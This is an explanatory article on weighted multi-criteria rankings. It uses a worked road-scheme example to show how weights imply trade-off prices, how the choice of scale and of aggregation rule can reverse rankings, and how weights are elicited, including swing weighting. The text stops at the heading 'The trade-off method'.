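# Weights in multi-attribute rankings: what they mean, how to set them, and how to report their effect

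## What a weighted summary is and what a weight says

A weighted summary gives each of several options a single score. An analyst rates every option on a number of outcomes, assigns each outcome a weight and adds up the weighted ratings. University rankings, many indices of national well-being and many government appraisals of roads or hospitals work this way. The publisher often fixes the weights, but some tools let readers set them. The OECD's Better Life Index, for example, lets visitors compare countries using their own weights for health, income, housing and other parts of life. Weighted summaries belong to a wider family of methods called multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which compares options on several criteria at once, usually by scoring, weighting and combining.

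Rankings need weights because the best option on one outcome is rarely the best on the others. Keeney and Raiffa (1993) point out in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty* that nobody can maximise benefits and minimise costs at the same time, or share a pie by giving every child the largest piece. Weights set how much of one outcome to give up for an improvement in another.

### The table of options

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each option and a column for each attribute, which is an outcome measured for every option. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for UK officials, gives the example of a table from the consumer magazine *Which?* that compares seven toasters on price, evenness of toasting, number of drawbacks and other attributes. Consumer magazines commonly stop at the table, which suits them because their thousands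 of readers have different priorities. A public body with one road to build has to go further, because it must choose a single option.

For each of three imaginary road schemes, A, B and C, planners have estimated what it would cost, how many serious injuries it would prevent in a year and how many minutes it would save on a typical journey.

| Scheme | Cost (£m) | Serious injuries prevented a year | Minutes saved per journey |
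|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| C | 14 | 2 | 8 |

A is the cheapest, B the safest and C the fastest. Before setting weights, the planners can look for a dominated option, one that some other option matches or beats on every attribute and beats on at least one. A fourth scheme that cost £20m and otherwise performed exactly like A would be dominated, and they could drop it without debating priorities. None of the three actual schemes is dominated. The Department for Communities and Local Government describes dominance as rare in practice.

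### From the table to a total

Pounds, injuries and minutes cannot be added together, so the planners first convert each column to a common scale. The worst performance on each attribute gets a value score of 0, the best gets 1, and the others fall in between in proportion. The distance from worst to best is the attribute's range, which is £10m for cost, 8 injuries for safety and 6 minutes for time. Scheme A prevents 4 injuries, 2 more than the worst scheme, so its injury score is 2/8 = 0.25. Lower costs are better, so Scheme C, which at £14m is £6m cheaper than the most expensive scheme, has a cost score of 6/10 = 0.6.

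| Scheme | Cost score | Injury score | Time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.167 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The total for each scheme is then the weighted sum

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃, or V = Σ w·v for short,

where each v is a value score and each w is the weight on that attribute. In the standard form that Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, set out, the weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. An option with the worst performance on everything therefore totals 0, and one with the best performance on everything totals 1.

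With equal weights of one third, C ranks first with a total of (0.6 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.533. But the planners could have picked other weights, so here are the totals for three sets, with the weights in the order cost, injuries, time.

| Weights | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.417 | 0.389 | 0.533 | C |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.350 | 0.633 | 0.320 | B |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.675 | 0.317 | 0.460 | A |

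The table of facts is the same in every row, and each scheme comes first once.

The weight space is the set of all possible combinations of weights. With three attributes it is a flat triangle, because the weights sum to 1 and any two of them fix the third. Each corner puts all the weight on one attribute, and the center weights them equally. A ranks first at the cost corner, B at the injury corner and C at the time corner. The first-ranked option changes at boundaries between the corners.

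The weighted sum lets strengths make up for weaknesses. C prevents the fewest injuries and scores zero for safety, yet at equal weights it wins because of the time it saves. In the view of the Department for Communities and Local Government, most public decisions allow this kind of compensation, though it may be unacceptable in some cases, perhaps where ethical issues are central. The sum also only ranks the options in the table, so a score of 0.533 does not show that C is worth building at all. The department acknowledges that its own method, MCDA, cannot establish that an action does more good than harm, as a cost-benefit analysis can, and that doing nothing might be better than the "best" option.

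### What a weight means

The same manual defines a weight as the relative value of moving from the bottom to the top of an attribute's scale. So a weight of 0.6 on injuries means that going from 2 injuries prevented a year to 10 has 60% of the combined value of that improvement, the £10m saving and the 6-minute saving.

From this a little algebra gives a price. Preventing one more injury a year moves a scheme an eighth of the way along the injury scale, and so adds w_injury ÷ 8 to its total. Cutting the cost by £1m moves it a tenth of the way along the cost scale and adds w_cost ÷ 10. Suppose a scheme becomes £x million dearer and prevents one more injury a year, and its total stays exactly where it was. Then the gain and the loss are equal:

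x × (w_cost ÷ 10) = w_injury ÷ 8, so x = (w_injury ÷ 8) ÷ (w_cost ÷ 10).

This x is the trade-off rate between injuries and money. A trade-off rate is the amount of one attribute, in its own units, that is equal in value to one unit of another under the weights. The three sets of weights give the following rates.

| Weights (cost, injuries, time) | Value of preventing one serious injury a year | First place |
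|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | £1.25m | C |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | £3.75m | B |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | £0.625m | A |

The highest figure is six times the lowest. Equal weights imply prices, as any other weights do, including a price for time. Under equal weights, one minute off a typical journey is worth £1.67m, which is more than preventing a serious injury every year. A planner who chose equal weights to stay neutral has endorsed that comparison, and may well disagree with it.

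The prices reproduce the ranking exactly. For example, C costs £4m more than A and prevents 2 fewer injuries, which at the equal-weight price of £1.25m each is a loss of £2.5m. It also saves 6 more minutes, a gain of £10m at equal weights. C is therefore ahead by £3.5m, and dividing the gap between their weighted totals by the value of £1m gives the same figure. Converting everything into money in this way is called pricing out, and a weighted sum does the same thing without showing the prices.

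A trade-off rate also has a clear meaning, because it refers to a choice somebody could face, such as whether to spend £1.25m more on a version of a road that prevents one more injury a year. This answers an old objection to this kind of scoring from some economists, who have doubted that statements about strength of preference have any clear meaning. Smith and Dyer report that Mark Machina, asked whether one improvement was bigger than another, said he would ask what the question meant.

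### Why a weight is a value judgement

With better traffic data, the planners could correct any error in their estimate that scheme A would prevent 4 injuries, but they could not determine whether a prevented injury is worth £0.625m or £3.75m. Three people can agree on every cell of the table and still choose three different roads without any of them making a mistake.

Edwards (1976), in *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making*, holds that experts can often judge how an option performs on an attribute, but that people are entitled to disagree about how much the attribute counts. He thought that most disputes over public policy come down to this second question, and that they are usually about degree. Rich and poor countries, for example, may both want more industry and less pollution but differ over how much of one to give up for the other. Without explicit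 weights, he argued, the two sides repeat the same dispute with every new decision.

People's values are arguably facts too, and a researcher can measure them. In *Composite indicators of well-being*, Tarantola and Giachin Ricca (2011) use survey answers from across the European Union to estimate how life satisfaction varies with a set of national indicators, and take the resulting coefficients as weights. They call these weights objective, while granting that they derive from subjective evaluations. The method replaces a panel's opinion with evidence, but somebody still has to decide that satisfaction is the right thing to measure and that the survey covers the right people. For a road, the candidates might include ministers, officials, the general public or nearby residents. The manual for UK officials leaves the choice among such groups to the analyst and advises making it openly.

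Leaving out the weights does not avoid the judgement. People tend to add up the rows of a bare table by eye. The Department for Communities and Local Government calls this a misuse of the table, because it treats all the criteria as equally important when nobody has established that they are. It considers nearly all decisions to imply some system of weights, even if that system is unwritten or inconsistent.

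### "Safety matters more than cost"

In everyday speech a weight is a measure of importance. Someone who puts 0.6 on injuries and 0.2 on cost would probably say that safety matters more than cost, or three times as much. Tarantola and Giachin Ricca observe that developers of composite indices (published scores that combine several indicators) customarily assign weights as measures of importance, although in a weighted sum the weights work as trade-offs.

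The statement "safety matters more than cost" cannot determine which road to build, because it is true of weights that put different schemes first. Under the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, B, the safest scheme, wins easily. Under 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, injuries still have the largest weight, but A, the cheapest scheme, beats B by 0.525 to 0.517. The prices implied by the weights do determine the choice. The first set values a prevented injury at £3.75m and the second at about £1.56m.

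Taken literally, the slogan would also commit the speaker to paying any sum for the smallest gain in safety, which hardly anyone means. The slogan leaves out the amount. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much an option must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. Here, the trade-off is how many millions the planners should be ready to spend to go from 2 prevented injuries a year to 10. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the answer is £30m, three times the difference in cost between the cheapest and most expensive schemes.

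The answer depends on the range "2 to 10" as much as on the weight of 0.6. If the table had included a scheme that prevented 50 injuries, the same weight would have covered a much wider range and implied a different trade-off, so we have to choose the scales before the weights.

### When it is legitimate to add

Adding scores makes sense only if people's preferences over any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the rest, a property called mutual preferential independence. Suppose two roads both cost £20m, and a planner prefers the one that prevents 10 injuries and saves 3 minutes to the one that prevents 2 and saves 8. She must have the same preference if both roads cost £10m, or any other sum. Smith and Dyer explain that with three or more attributes, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for an additive value function to exist. With only two, trade-offs must also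 meet a further condition.

A house purchase can violate this condition. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, imagines a buyer weighing floor space against price. If the house is cheap, he has money left for parties and wants the extra space. If it is expensive, he can't afford parties, and the extra space is only more to clean. No fixed number of points for a larger house can represent his preferences, because whether he wants the space depends on the price. For the roads the condition looks reasonable, since it is hard to see why the trade-off between injuries and minutes should change with the construction budget. But this is an assumption about the planner's preferences, which she can confirm.

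A second, less obvious requirement is difference independence, which means that an improvement on one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Analysts usually score one attribute at a time, for instance by asking which level lies halfway in value between the worst and the best. That question has a usable answer only if difference independence holds. Smith and Dyer came upon this requirement while arguing about a US Air Force study that used an additive function with 134 attributes to compare 43 concepts for military systems.

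Their example is a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length, and a term for how much the person can consume. These preferences satisfy the first condition, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. (This works only for lengths above zero. A life extension of no duration has no value however good the health, which is why Morton says that length and quality do not add.) If an analyst asked for the midpoint between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1, the person would naturally say 0.6, but the correct additive function needs 0.447. A sum built on 0.6 can rank lives in an order the person would reject, even though every answer was honest. Scoring quality by itself misses the fact that better health is worth more to this person when there are more years in which to enjoy it.

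Edwards thought that violations do very little harm in practice. He argued that even substantial departures barely change the totals, and change the ranking still less, so long as more of each attribute is always better, or always worse, whatever the levels of the others. He cautioned, however, that when the task is to pick one option, as it is with the road schemes, the serious contenders tend to be good at different things, and the more sharply they differ in this way, the worse the approximation becomes. In 1976 he knew of no study that showed how much worse. For a short list like A, B and C, it is therefore worth asking the planner, as Smith and Dyer recommend, whether her trade-offs between two attributes depend on the others, and whether the value of an improvement depends on the other attributes.

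### Where the method comes from

Ronald Howard coined the term "decision analysis" in 1966, according to *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation* (Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg, 2012). Howard Raiffa did some of the early work, and he and Ralph Keeney then extended it to decisions with several objectives. The UK manual calls their 1976 book, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, the breakthrough that turned an abstract theory of rational choice into procedures people could use. By then they had been working on it for more than five years. They had circulated the manuscript at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Laxenburg, Austria, partly to collect comments, as *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975). *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) had already surveyed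 applications, including the siting of airports and power plants and the choice of medical treatment.

Ward Edwards presented his rival procedure, the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique (SMART), at a conference of the same institute in October 1975. It appeared as a report in 1976 and as a journal article in 1977. The respondent ranks the attributes, gives the least important one 10 points and rates the others in proportion to it. Dividing each rating by the sum of the ratings produces the weights. Ratings of 10 for cost, 10 for time and 30 for injuries give weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Those weights imply a value of £3.75m for a prevented injury, although the respondent never thought about a price. Edwards knew that the ratings had to work as trade-offs once they entered the weighted sum, and he warned that respondents usually need careful instruction to understand this.

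The two approaches differ over what it is reasonable to ask of people. Keeney and Raiffa ask the decision-maker directly how much of one objective to give up for a fixed improvement in another. Their models can also handle uncertainty and attributes that interact, but the general form is so complex that the Department for Communities and Local Government would leave it to specialists on major projects. Edwards distrusted questions about hypothetical choices. In his experience the answers were unreliable, and the questions bored busy officials until they either gave up or said whatever the sequence of questions seemed to suggest. He asked instead for simple ratings on a short list of attributes (eight was plenty, he thought, and fifteen too many), and the US Office of Child Development used his method to plan its research programme for 1974. Two decades later, *SMARTS and SMARTER* (Edwards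 and Barron, 1994) presented improved versions of the method.

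## Choosing the scales and the rule for combining scores

A weight describes a move from one end of a scale to the other, so it has no meaning until somebody fixes the two ends. The planners in the road example took the ends from the schemes. Suppose there is a fourth scheme, D, which costs £50m, prevents 3 serious injuries a year and saves 3 minutes per journey. Scheme B saves the same time, prevents 7 more injuries a year and costs £30m less, so B dominates D. The planners add D to the table for completeness and keep their equal weights.

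| Scheme | Cost score before D | Cost score with D | Injury score | Time score | Sum before D | Sum with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.167 | 1.167 | 1.917 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| D | – | 0 | 0.125 | 0.167 | – | 0.292 |

The order has changed from C, A, B to B, C, A, although the weights and the facts about those three schemes are the same.

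D widened the cost range from £10m to £40m. The weight on cost is still one third, so each million now counts for a quarter as much, and the implied money value of everything else is four times as high. The value of preventing one more serious injury a year rises from £1.25m to £5m, and the value of a minute from £1.67m to £6.67m.

B overtakes A once D, the fourth scheme, costs more than about £21m, and overtakes C once D costs more than £46m. A supporter of B could therefore make B win by submitting an expensive road scheme as D, even if nobody wants it built.

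The arithmetic behind this is short. Let R be the range of an attribute and x an option's performance in its own units, counted so that more is better. The gap between the totals of two options P and Q is

V(P) − V(Q) = Σ (w ÷ R) × (x_P − x_Q).

The weight matters only through w ÷ R, the value of one unit of the attribute. A planner who wants to keep the same trade-offs when a range changes must change the weight in the same proportion. Here she multiplies the cost weight by four and rescales the weights to sum to 1, which gives 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167. C then leads again with 0.767, followed by A with 0.708 and B with 0.694. A prevented injury is still worth £1.25m.

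In *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008), Katie Steele and her colleagues point out that if the weights stay constant, the final ranking under any weighted average depends on the scales the analyst chose for scoring. They accept that such methods can be useful, but object to setting weights and scales as if the two were unrelated.

### Local and global scales

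A local scale takes its ends from the options being compared, as the planners' scales did. A global scale takes them from reference points independent of those options, such as a legal limit or the worst result likely in decisions of that kind. Before any scheme is proposed, the planners might decide that a cost of £40m scores 0 and a cost of nothing scores 1, that injuries run from 0 to 20 and that minutes run from 0 to 10. With equal weights, C then totals 0.517, B 0.433 and A 0.383. Adding D changes none of these totals. D's cost lies beyond the end of the scale, so its cost score is −0.25, which causes no problem in a weighted sum.

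For a weighted sum, this stability follows from the formula above. *PEJWAK* (2026) introduces a more elaborate method of aggregation and proves the same property for it. If the weights and the ends of the scales are fixed independently of the options, adding or removing an option never reverses the order of two others. A range can also change without causing a reversal. In the paper's worked example, removing any one option changed at least one range, but five of the removals reversed no pairs.

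The Department for Communities and Local Government advises that the choice between local and global scales should make no difference to the ranking. Martin and Mazzotta (2018) give a counterexample in *Non-monetary valuation using Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, with four options, four criteria and a weight of 0.25 on each criterion. On global scales the fourth option beats the first by 65 points to 63, but on local scales the first beats the fourth by 66 to 58. The options covered only part of the global scale on three of the criteria, and local scaling stretched each of those parts to full length.

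Both positions are defensible because they make different assumptions about the weights. Martin and Mazzotta kept a weight of 0.25 on every criterion when the ranges changed. If those weights were right for the global scales, the equivalent weights on the local scales are 0.32, 0.23, 0.21 and 0.24, and with these the fourth option leads again, by 63 to 60. The manual's advice holds if the analyst sets the weights to suit the scale, but not if the analyst uses the same weights on different scales, as anyone who uses equal weights by habit does.

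In practice, the choice depends on which kind of scale makes it easier to get the weights right. Local scales need no extra judgements about what counts as an extreme, and the Department for Communities and Local Government finds it easier to construct weights on them. Respondents can also look at the actual gaps between the options. However, an option added late can move the ends of a local scale, and all the weights already given then refer to the old range.

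Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, argues for global scales with an example about three cars. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900. The buyer puts 0.7 of the weight on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. On local scales from 0 to 10, the Cavalier scores 10 on price and the Accord scores 0, although their prices differ by only $200. The Cavalier wins with 7.0 points to the Saturn's 4.1 and the Accord's 3.0, even though the Accord is better on everything except price. Monat's global scale for price instead runs from a price the buyer considers terrible to one the buyer considers excellent. If these are $20,000 and $12,000, the three prices score between 4.9 and 5.1, and the Accord wins.

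The standard remedy would be to keep the local scale and cut the weight on price to suit its $200 range. Monat objects that people cut it too little. He tested this on 42 students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute with three similar cars priced at about $23,000. With global scales and ordinary importance weights, the Accord came first and the Saturn ranked above the Cavalier for all 42. With local scales and weights for the local ranges, the Accord still came first for 41, but for six the Cavalier ranked above the Saturn, which cost $100 more and was slightly better on fuel economy and style.

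This supports global scales in a narrow class of cases. Monat deliberately chose problems in which the options hardly differed on an attribute that people care about, which is where local scales do worst. When he repeated the test with electric guitars, few respondents gave price a high weight, and the two approaches produced nearly the same results.

The global scales also varied widely between respondents. The price they considered terrible for a family car ranged from $22,000, less than any car on the list cost, to $60,000. Two buyers who both give price a weight of 0.3 can therefore value a dollar very differently without noticing. Monat accepts that researchers still have to find out how accurately people can name such extremes.

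Contrary to another of his suspicions, the formula shows that combining global scales with weights for the full move from worst to best does not count the range twice, as long as the question put to the respondent describes the same two ends that define 0 and 1.

Monat's respondents mostly set the ends of their global scales from experience if they knew the product well and from imagination if they didn't. He rejects a scale that covers every conceivable value, such as $0 to $10 trillion for a dozen eggs, because all real prices would then look the same. Scales based on experience can also become outdated. In 1973 a colleague of his considered 40 cents a terrible price for a gallon of petrol.

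### The Better Life Index

The OECD's Better Life Index normalises its figures, which means putting them on a common scale, with a minimum–maximum formula. Since the 2025 update the index has used 24 indicators, and the OECD converts each of them with

(value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum).

If a high figure is bad, as with homicides, the OECD subtracts the result from 1. Each of the eleven topics then gets the plain average of its one to three indicators. The score for work and job quality, for example, averages the employment rate, the gender wage gap and long paid working hours. About 8% of the data are estimates that fill gaps. In the original index of 2011, 0 and 1 were the results of the worst and best countries, according to *OECD’s “Better life index”* (Kasparian and Rolland, 2012), although the OECD describes them as the worst and best possible outcomes, which sounds like a global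 scale. The OECD warns against comparing one release with another.

Scales of this kind can turn a small difference into a large one. Kasparian and Rolland point out that all the countries in the 2011 index had similar amounts of time for leisure and personal care. Mexico scored 0 although it was only about two hours a week behind the best countries. The formula stretches a gap of that size as far as it stretches a gap between rich and poor, and a visitor moving a slider cannot tell which kind of gap the weight will apply to.

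Changes in other countries can also reverse the order of two countries whose own figures stay the same. Kasparian and Rolland give an example with two equally weighted topics. Country B has 55 on the first topic and 40 on the second, and Country C has 45 and 60. When the countries' figures range from 0 to 100 on both topics, C beats B by 5.25 to 4.75. Then the best country doubles its figure on the second topic to 200, and the worst improves from 0 to 20 on the first. (The printed table puts that 20 in the wrong column, but the scores work out only this way.) B now beats C by 3.19 to 3.06. Unlike in the example with scheme D, nothing new has entered the ranking, and the weights are still equal.

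Kasparian and Rolland's remaining point is that averaging indicators within a topic usually narrows the range of its scores. A topic with a single indicator always spans the full scale, because the worst country scores 0 and the best scores 1. In 2011 the environment topic was like this, since its only indicator was particulate pollution in large cities. A topic with several indicators rarely spans the full scale, because the country that is worst on one indicator is usually not worst on the others. If the average runs only from 0.3 to 0.8, moving from the worst country to the best on that topic adds half as much to the total as the same move on a single-indicator topic with the same weight. Users could correct for this by raising the weight on topics with narrower ranges, but only if they were told about the problem.

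### Whether a reversal is a mistake

Rank reversal is a change in the order of existing options after another option is added or removed. Specialists have argued about it for decades, beginning with the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a popular method in which people usually compare items two at a time. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, trace the dispute to work by Belton and Gear, who showed that adding a dominated option or a near copy of an existing one can reorder the rest. In the original AHP, the scores on each criterion add up to 1 across the options, so adding an option lowers the scores of the others. If two options are tied at 0.5 and a copy of one is added, each of the three scores about a third, and the original tie can break.

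Thomas Saaty, who devised the AHP, and Luis Vargas defended such reversals by arguing that a different set of options can be a different decision. They have a point, since a planner who learns from scheme D that roads can cost £50m may come to see £10m as a small sum and revise her prices. But in the road example she revised nothing, and the formula quadrupled the value of a prevented injury without anyone deciding that it should. Saaty and Vargas also proposed a version of the AHP that scores each option against the best one, which makes it less sensitive to adding irrelevant options.

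How often this happens depends on the test. Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, reproduced 27 worked examples from publications on 20 methods. When they made the losing options worse, the winner stayed first in 26 of the 27. When they compared the options two at a time and rebuilt the ranking from the results, they recovered the original order in only 14.

The figure of 26 offers little reassurance about a case like scheme D, because Cabral and colleagues worsened each losing option by no more than roughly its gap to the next one down, whereas D costs £30m more than the most expensive of the other schemes. The road schemes also fail the test of comparing options in pairs. With only two options, every local score is either 0 or 1, so a score with equal weights just counts the attributes on which each option is ahead. B then beats A, A beats C and C beats B, so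 the comparisons form a cycle and give no ranking.

Fixed reference points also solve the problem in other methods. TOPSIS, for example, ranks options by how close they are to an ideal point and how far from a worst point. *TOPSIS-RAD* (2026) takes both points from the decision-maker's preferences instead of from the best and worst figures in the table.

### Rules for combining the scores

Specialists call the weighted sum a compensatory rule, because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses, and it does so at a constant rate. A common alternative is the weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

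G = v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × v₃^w₃.

The table below applies equal weights to the global scales above. The last column ranks each scheme by its worst score, the strictest of the alternatives Kasparian and Rolland suggest for the Better Life Index.

| Scheme | Cost score | Injury score | Time score | Weighted sum | Geometric mean | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.383 | 0.311 | 0.2 |
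| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.433 | 0.422 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.517 | 0.373 | 0.1 |

C wins under the weighted sum, but B, which has no very low score, wins under the other two rules.

The geometric mean still allows compensation, but the worse a score is, the more it takes to make up for a further loss. Under the weighted sum, one more prevented injury is worth £2m for every scheme. Under the geometric mean, it is worth about £1.8m for B, which already prevents 10 injuries, and about £8.7m for C, which prevents 2. Some planners will think safety should be valued this way, while others will object that an injured person matters just as much on one road as on another.

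The geometric mean also keeps the order the same when the top of a scale changes. If the planners doubled the top of the injury scale from 20 to 40, every injury score would halve and every total would shrink by the same factor. With a weighted sum, the order could change. This is why Mazurek and Calvo list multiplicative rules among the remedies for rank reversal. However, the geometric mean protects the order only against changes to the top of a scale, and a score of 0 on any attribute makes the whole total 0. On the original local scales, A, B and C each have a 0 somewhere, so all three would tie at 0.

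Other rules can reward balance to a chosen degree. An ordered weighted average applies its weights to an option's best, middle and worst scores, regardless of which attributes they come from. Compromise programming measures how far an option falls short of an ideal on each attribute and usually squares the weighted shortfalls before adding them, so one large shortfall counts for more than several small ones. The choice of rule can change the winner, as Martin and Mazzotta found when they applied compromise programming and a weighted sum to a published comparison of four land uses in southern Botswana. With equal weights, communal livestock grazing came first under the weighted sum, whichever kind of scale they used, and wildlife management areas came first under compromise programming. With the weights that the original researchers had obtained from stakeholders, grazing came first under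 both rules.

A planner can also rule out compensation between attributes, for example by rejecting any road that prevents fewer than 3 injuries. This excludes C, but also any otherwise excellent road that prevents only 2. The Department for Communities and Local Government warns that such thresholds can be arbitrary and considers non-compensatory procedures of limited value in practice.

### Weights that mean importance

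Munda and Nardo (2009), in *Noncompensatory/nonlinear composite indicators for ranking countries*, make a stronger case for non-compensatory rules. A weighted sum turns weights meant to express importance into trade-off rates, so Munda and Nardo conclude that a publisher who wants to keep the intended meaning has to use a different rule.

Their own rule compares the options in pairs. In each pair, an option receives the full weight of every attribute on which it does better. The final ranking is the one whose pairwise orderings have the largest total weight. With weights of 0.4 on cost, 0.5 on injuries and 0.1 on time, which put A narrowly ahead of B in a weighted sum, B beats A by 0.6 to 0.4 because it does better on both injuries and time. The rule does not use the ranges, so D could not change the result between A and B however much it cost.

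The rule's drawback is that it ignores the size of every difference. If B cost £200m instead of £20m, it would still lose the vote on cost to A and C, and with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 it would still come first. Equal weights again produce the circle in which B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, and three different rankings then tie for the best agreement.

The main reply to Munda and Nardo is that an analyst can ask for trade-offs directly, rather than start from importance, and use them in the weighted sum, which requires trade-offs. The UK government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* takes this approach. It recommends swing weighting, in which a weight has to reflect both the importance of a criterion and the gap between the best and worst options on it, and describes this as the critical element of the method.

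The reply is convincing for the roads, because a planner has to consider how many millions a scheme costs. Munda and Nardo's argument is strongest when a publisher has only survey answers about what matters most, or when the data support only an order from better to worse. A publisher in that position who computes a weighted sum is using trade-off rates that no respondent gave.

### Fixing the scales before anyone weights

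1. For each attribute, write down the unit, which direction is better and two reference points, before anybody sees how the options score. A legal limit, a target, the result of doing nothing and the worst outcome of similar past projects are all usable. The ends should leave room for late entrants without squeezing the real options into a small part of the scale.
2. Decide what happens to an option that falls outside the ends. In a weighted sum it can simply score below 0 or above 1. A geometric mean cannot use scores of 0 or less, so the bottom of its scale has to lie below anything that might turn up.
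3. Check that equal steps along the scale are equally valuable. The Department for Communities and Local Government gives the example of office space, where extra area adds little value beyond about 250 square metres. In that case the scores should follow a curve.
4. If a topic averages several indicators, look at the range of the average. Either rescale it or tell users how short it is.
5. Choose the combining rule by asking whether a good result may make up for a bad one, and at what price.
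6. Add a deliberately terrible option to the table, then take it out and remove each real option in turn. If the others ever change places, some part of the calculation still depends on the list of options.
7. Only now ask for weights, and print the two ends beside each question, so that the respondent weighs "from £40m to nothing" and not "cost". If an end has to move later, multiply the old weight by the new range divided by the old one and rescale all the weights to sum to 1, or ask again. With local scales, close the list of options first.

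## Asking people for their weights

Once the scales are in place, somebody has to decide how much a move along each one is worth. For the three roads, the moves are from a cost of £20m to £10m, from 2 serious injuries prevented a year to 10, and from 2 minutes saved per journey to 8. Suppose one planner answers for her department and tries several methods in turn. Her answers are invented, but the arithmetic is what an analyst would use. The easiest way to compare the results is by the implied value of preventing one serious injury a year, which on these scales is £1.25m times the injury weight divided by the cost weight.

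### Dividing 100 points

The quickest method is to ask the planner to divide 100 points among the attributes. She gives 60 to injuries and 20 each to cost and time. As in the earlier example, these weights put B first and value a prevented injury at £3.75m. In a variant called direct rating, she gives each attribute any number she likes, and the analyst divides each number by the total. This avoids a small defect of the fixed total, where the last attributes get whatever points remain. In the toaster example from the Department for Communities and Local Government, a family has 15 points left for its last two criteria and splits them 10 and 5.

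Both versions take a few minutes, require one number per attribute and no software, and are easy to understand. But the list usually contains only the names of the attributes, so when the planner wrote 60, she may have been thinking of road safety in general rather than 8 injuries a year. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) rejects weights obtained in this way as invalid. Its example is safety, which can get a very high weight even if the options hardly differ on it.

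Printing the range beside each attribute's name removes much of this problem. The toaster family considers the ranges in conversation. Fred cares most about evenness of toasting, but his daughter Caroline points out that every toaster on their shortlist toasts more evenly than average. They then divide their 100 points by comparing the differences between these toasters, giving evenness 15 and the £12 difference in price 30.

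### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, people compare the value of moving each attribute from its worst level to its best. The analyst describes an imaginary road with the worst level of every attribute. It costs £20m, prevents 2 injuries and saves 2 minutes. The analyst asks the planner which of the three she would improve to its best level first. She chooses injuries, so that improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. She would improve cost next and time last, and the analyst then asks how much each of those swings is worth compared with the 100.

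| Imaginary road | Cost (£m) | Injuries prevented a year | Minutes saved | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst on everything | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Injuries at their best | 20 | 10 | 2 | 100 | 0.455 |
| Cost at its best | 10 | 2 | 2 | 80 | 0.364 |
| Time at its best | 20 | 2 | 8 | 40 | 0.182 |

Each weight is the rating divided by 220, the sum of the ratings. B still comes first, but it now beats A by only 0.485 to 0.477, and a prevented injury is worth £1.56m, less than half the earlier figure.

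The Government Analysis Function suggests imaginary options like these and recommends asking for the order before the ratings, because people asked twice are more likely to give the same order than the same numbers. With n attributes, this takes about 2(n − 1) questions, or 18 for ten attributes.

UK guidance favours the method mainly because the question includes the range. But the answer is still a number that corresponds to no particular choice. If the planner had rated the cost swing at 85 instead of 80, A would have won, and few people can feel the difference between 80 and 85. A sensible analyst therefore converts the ratings back into a price and asks the planner whether she would really pay £1.56m to prevent one more injury a year.

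The Department for Communities and Local Government sets out a procedure for groups. The participants first agree which criterion has the biggest swing, comparing two at a time if there are many, and give it 100. For each of the other criteria, everybody writes down a rating without discussion. They then reveal their ratings by a show of hands, and the facilitator records the spread on a flip chart. Those with the highest and lowest ratings explain their reasons, and the group discusses them. A smaller set of people, usually the decision-maker or senior participants who can take a broad view, then decides the rating. The discussion therefore starts from what people thought before they heard each other, but only a few people set the final weights, and a published report should name them.

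*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* advises officials to allow at least half a day for scoring and weighting in all but the simplest workshops. With many attributes, a group can rate the swings within each family of related attributes, then compare the top swings across families. All the ratings in a family are then scaled by the same factor to match its top swing. Different specialists can rate different families, and people with a wider view can compare across them.

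The road example includes cost among the weighted criteria, whereas the Government Analysis Function's guide advises keeping it out. Following the guide, a group would weight only injuries and time, then compare the resulting benefit with each road's cost. This fits better with cost-benefit analysis, but the weights then don't include a price for injuries or time, so whoever compares benefits and costs at the end still has to decide how much the benefits are worth.

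### The trade-off method

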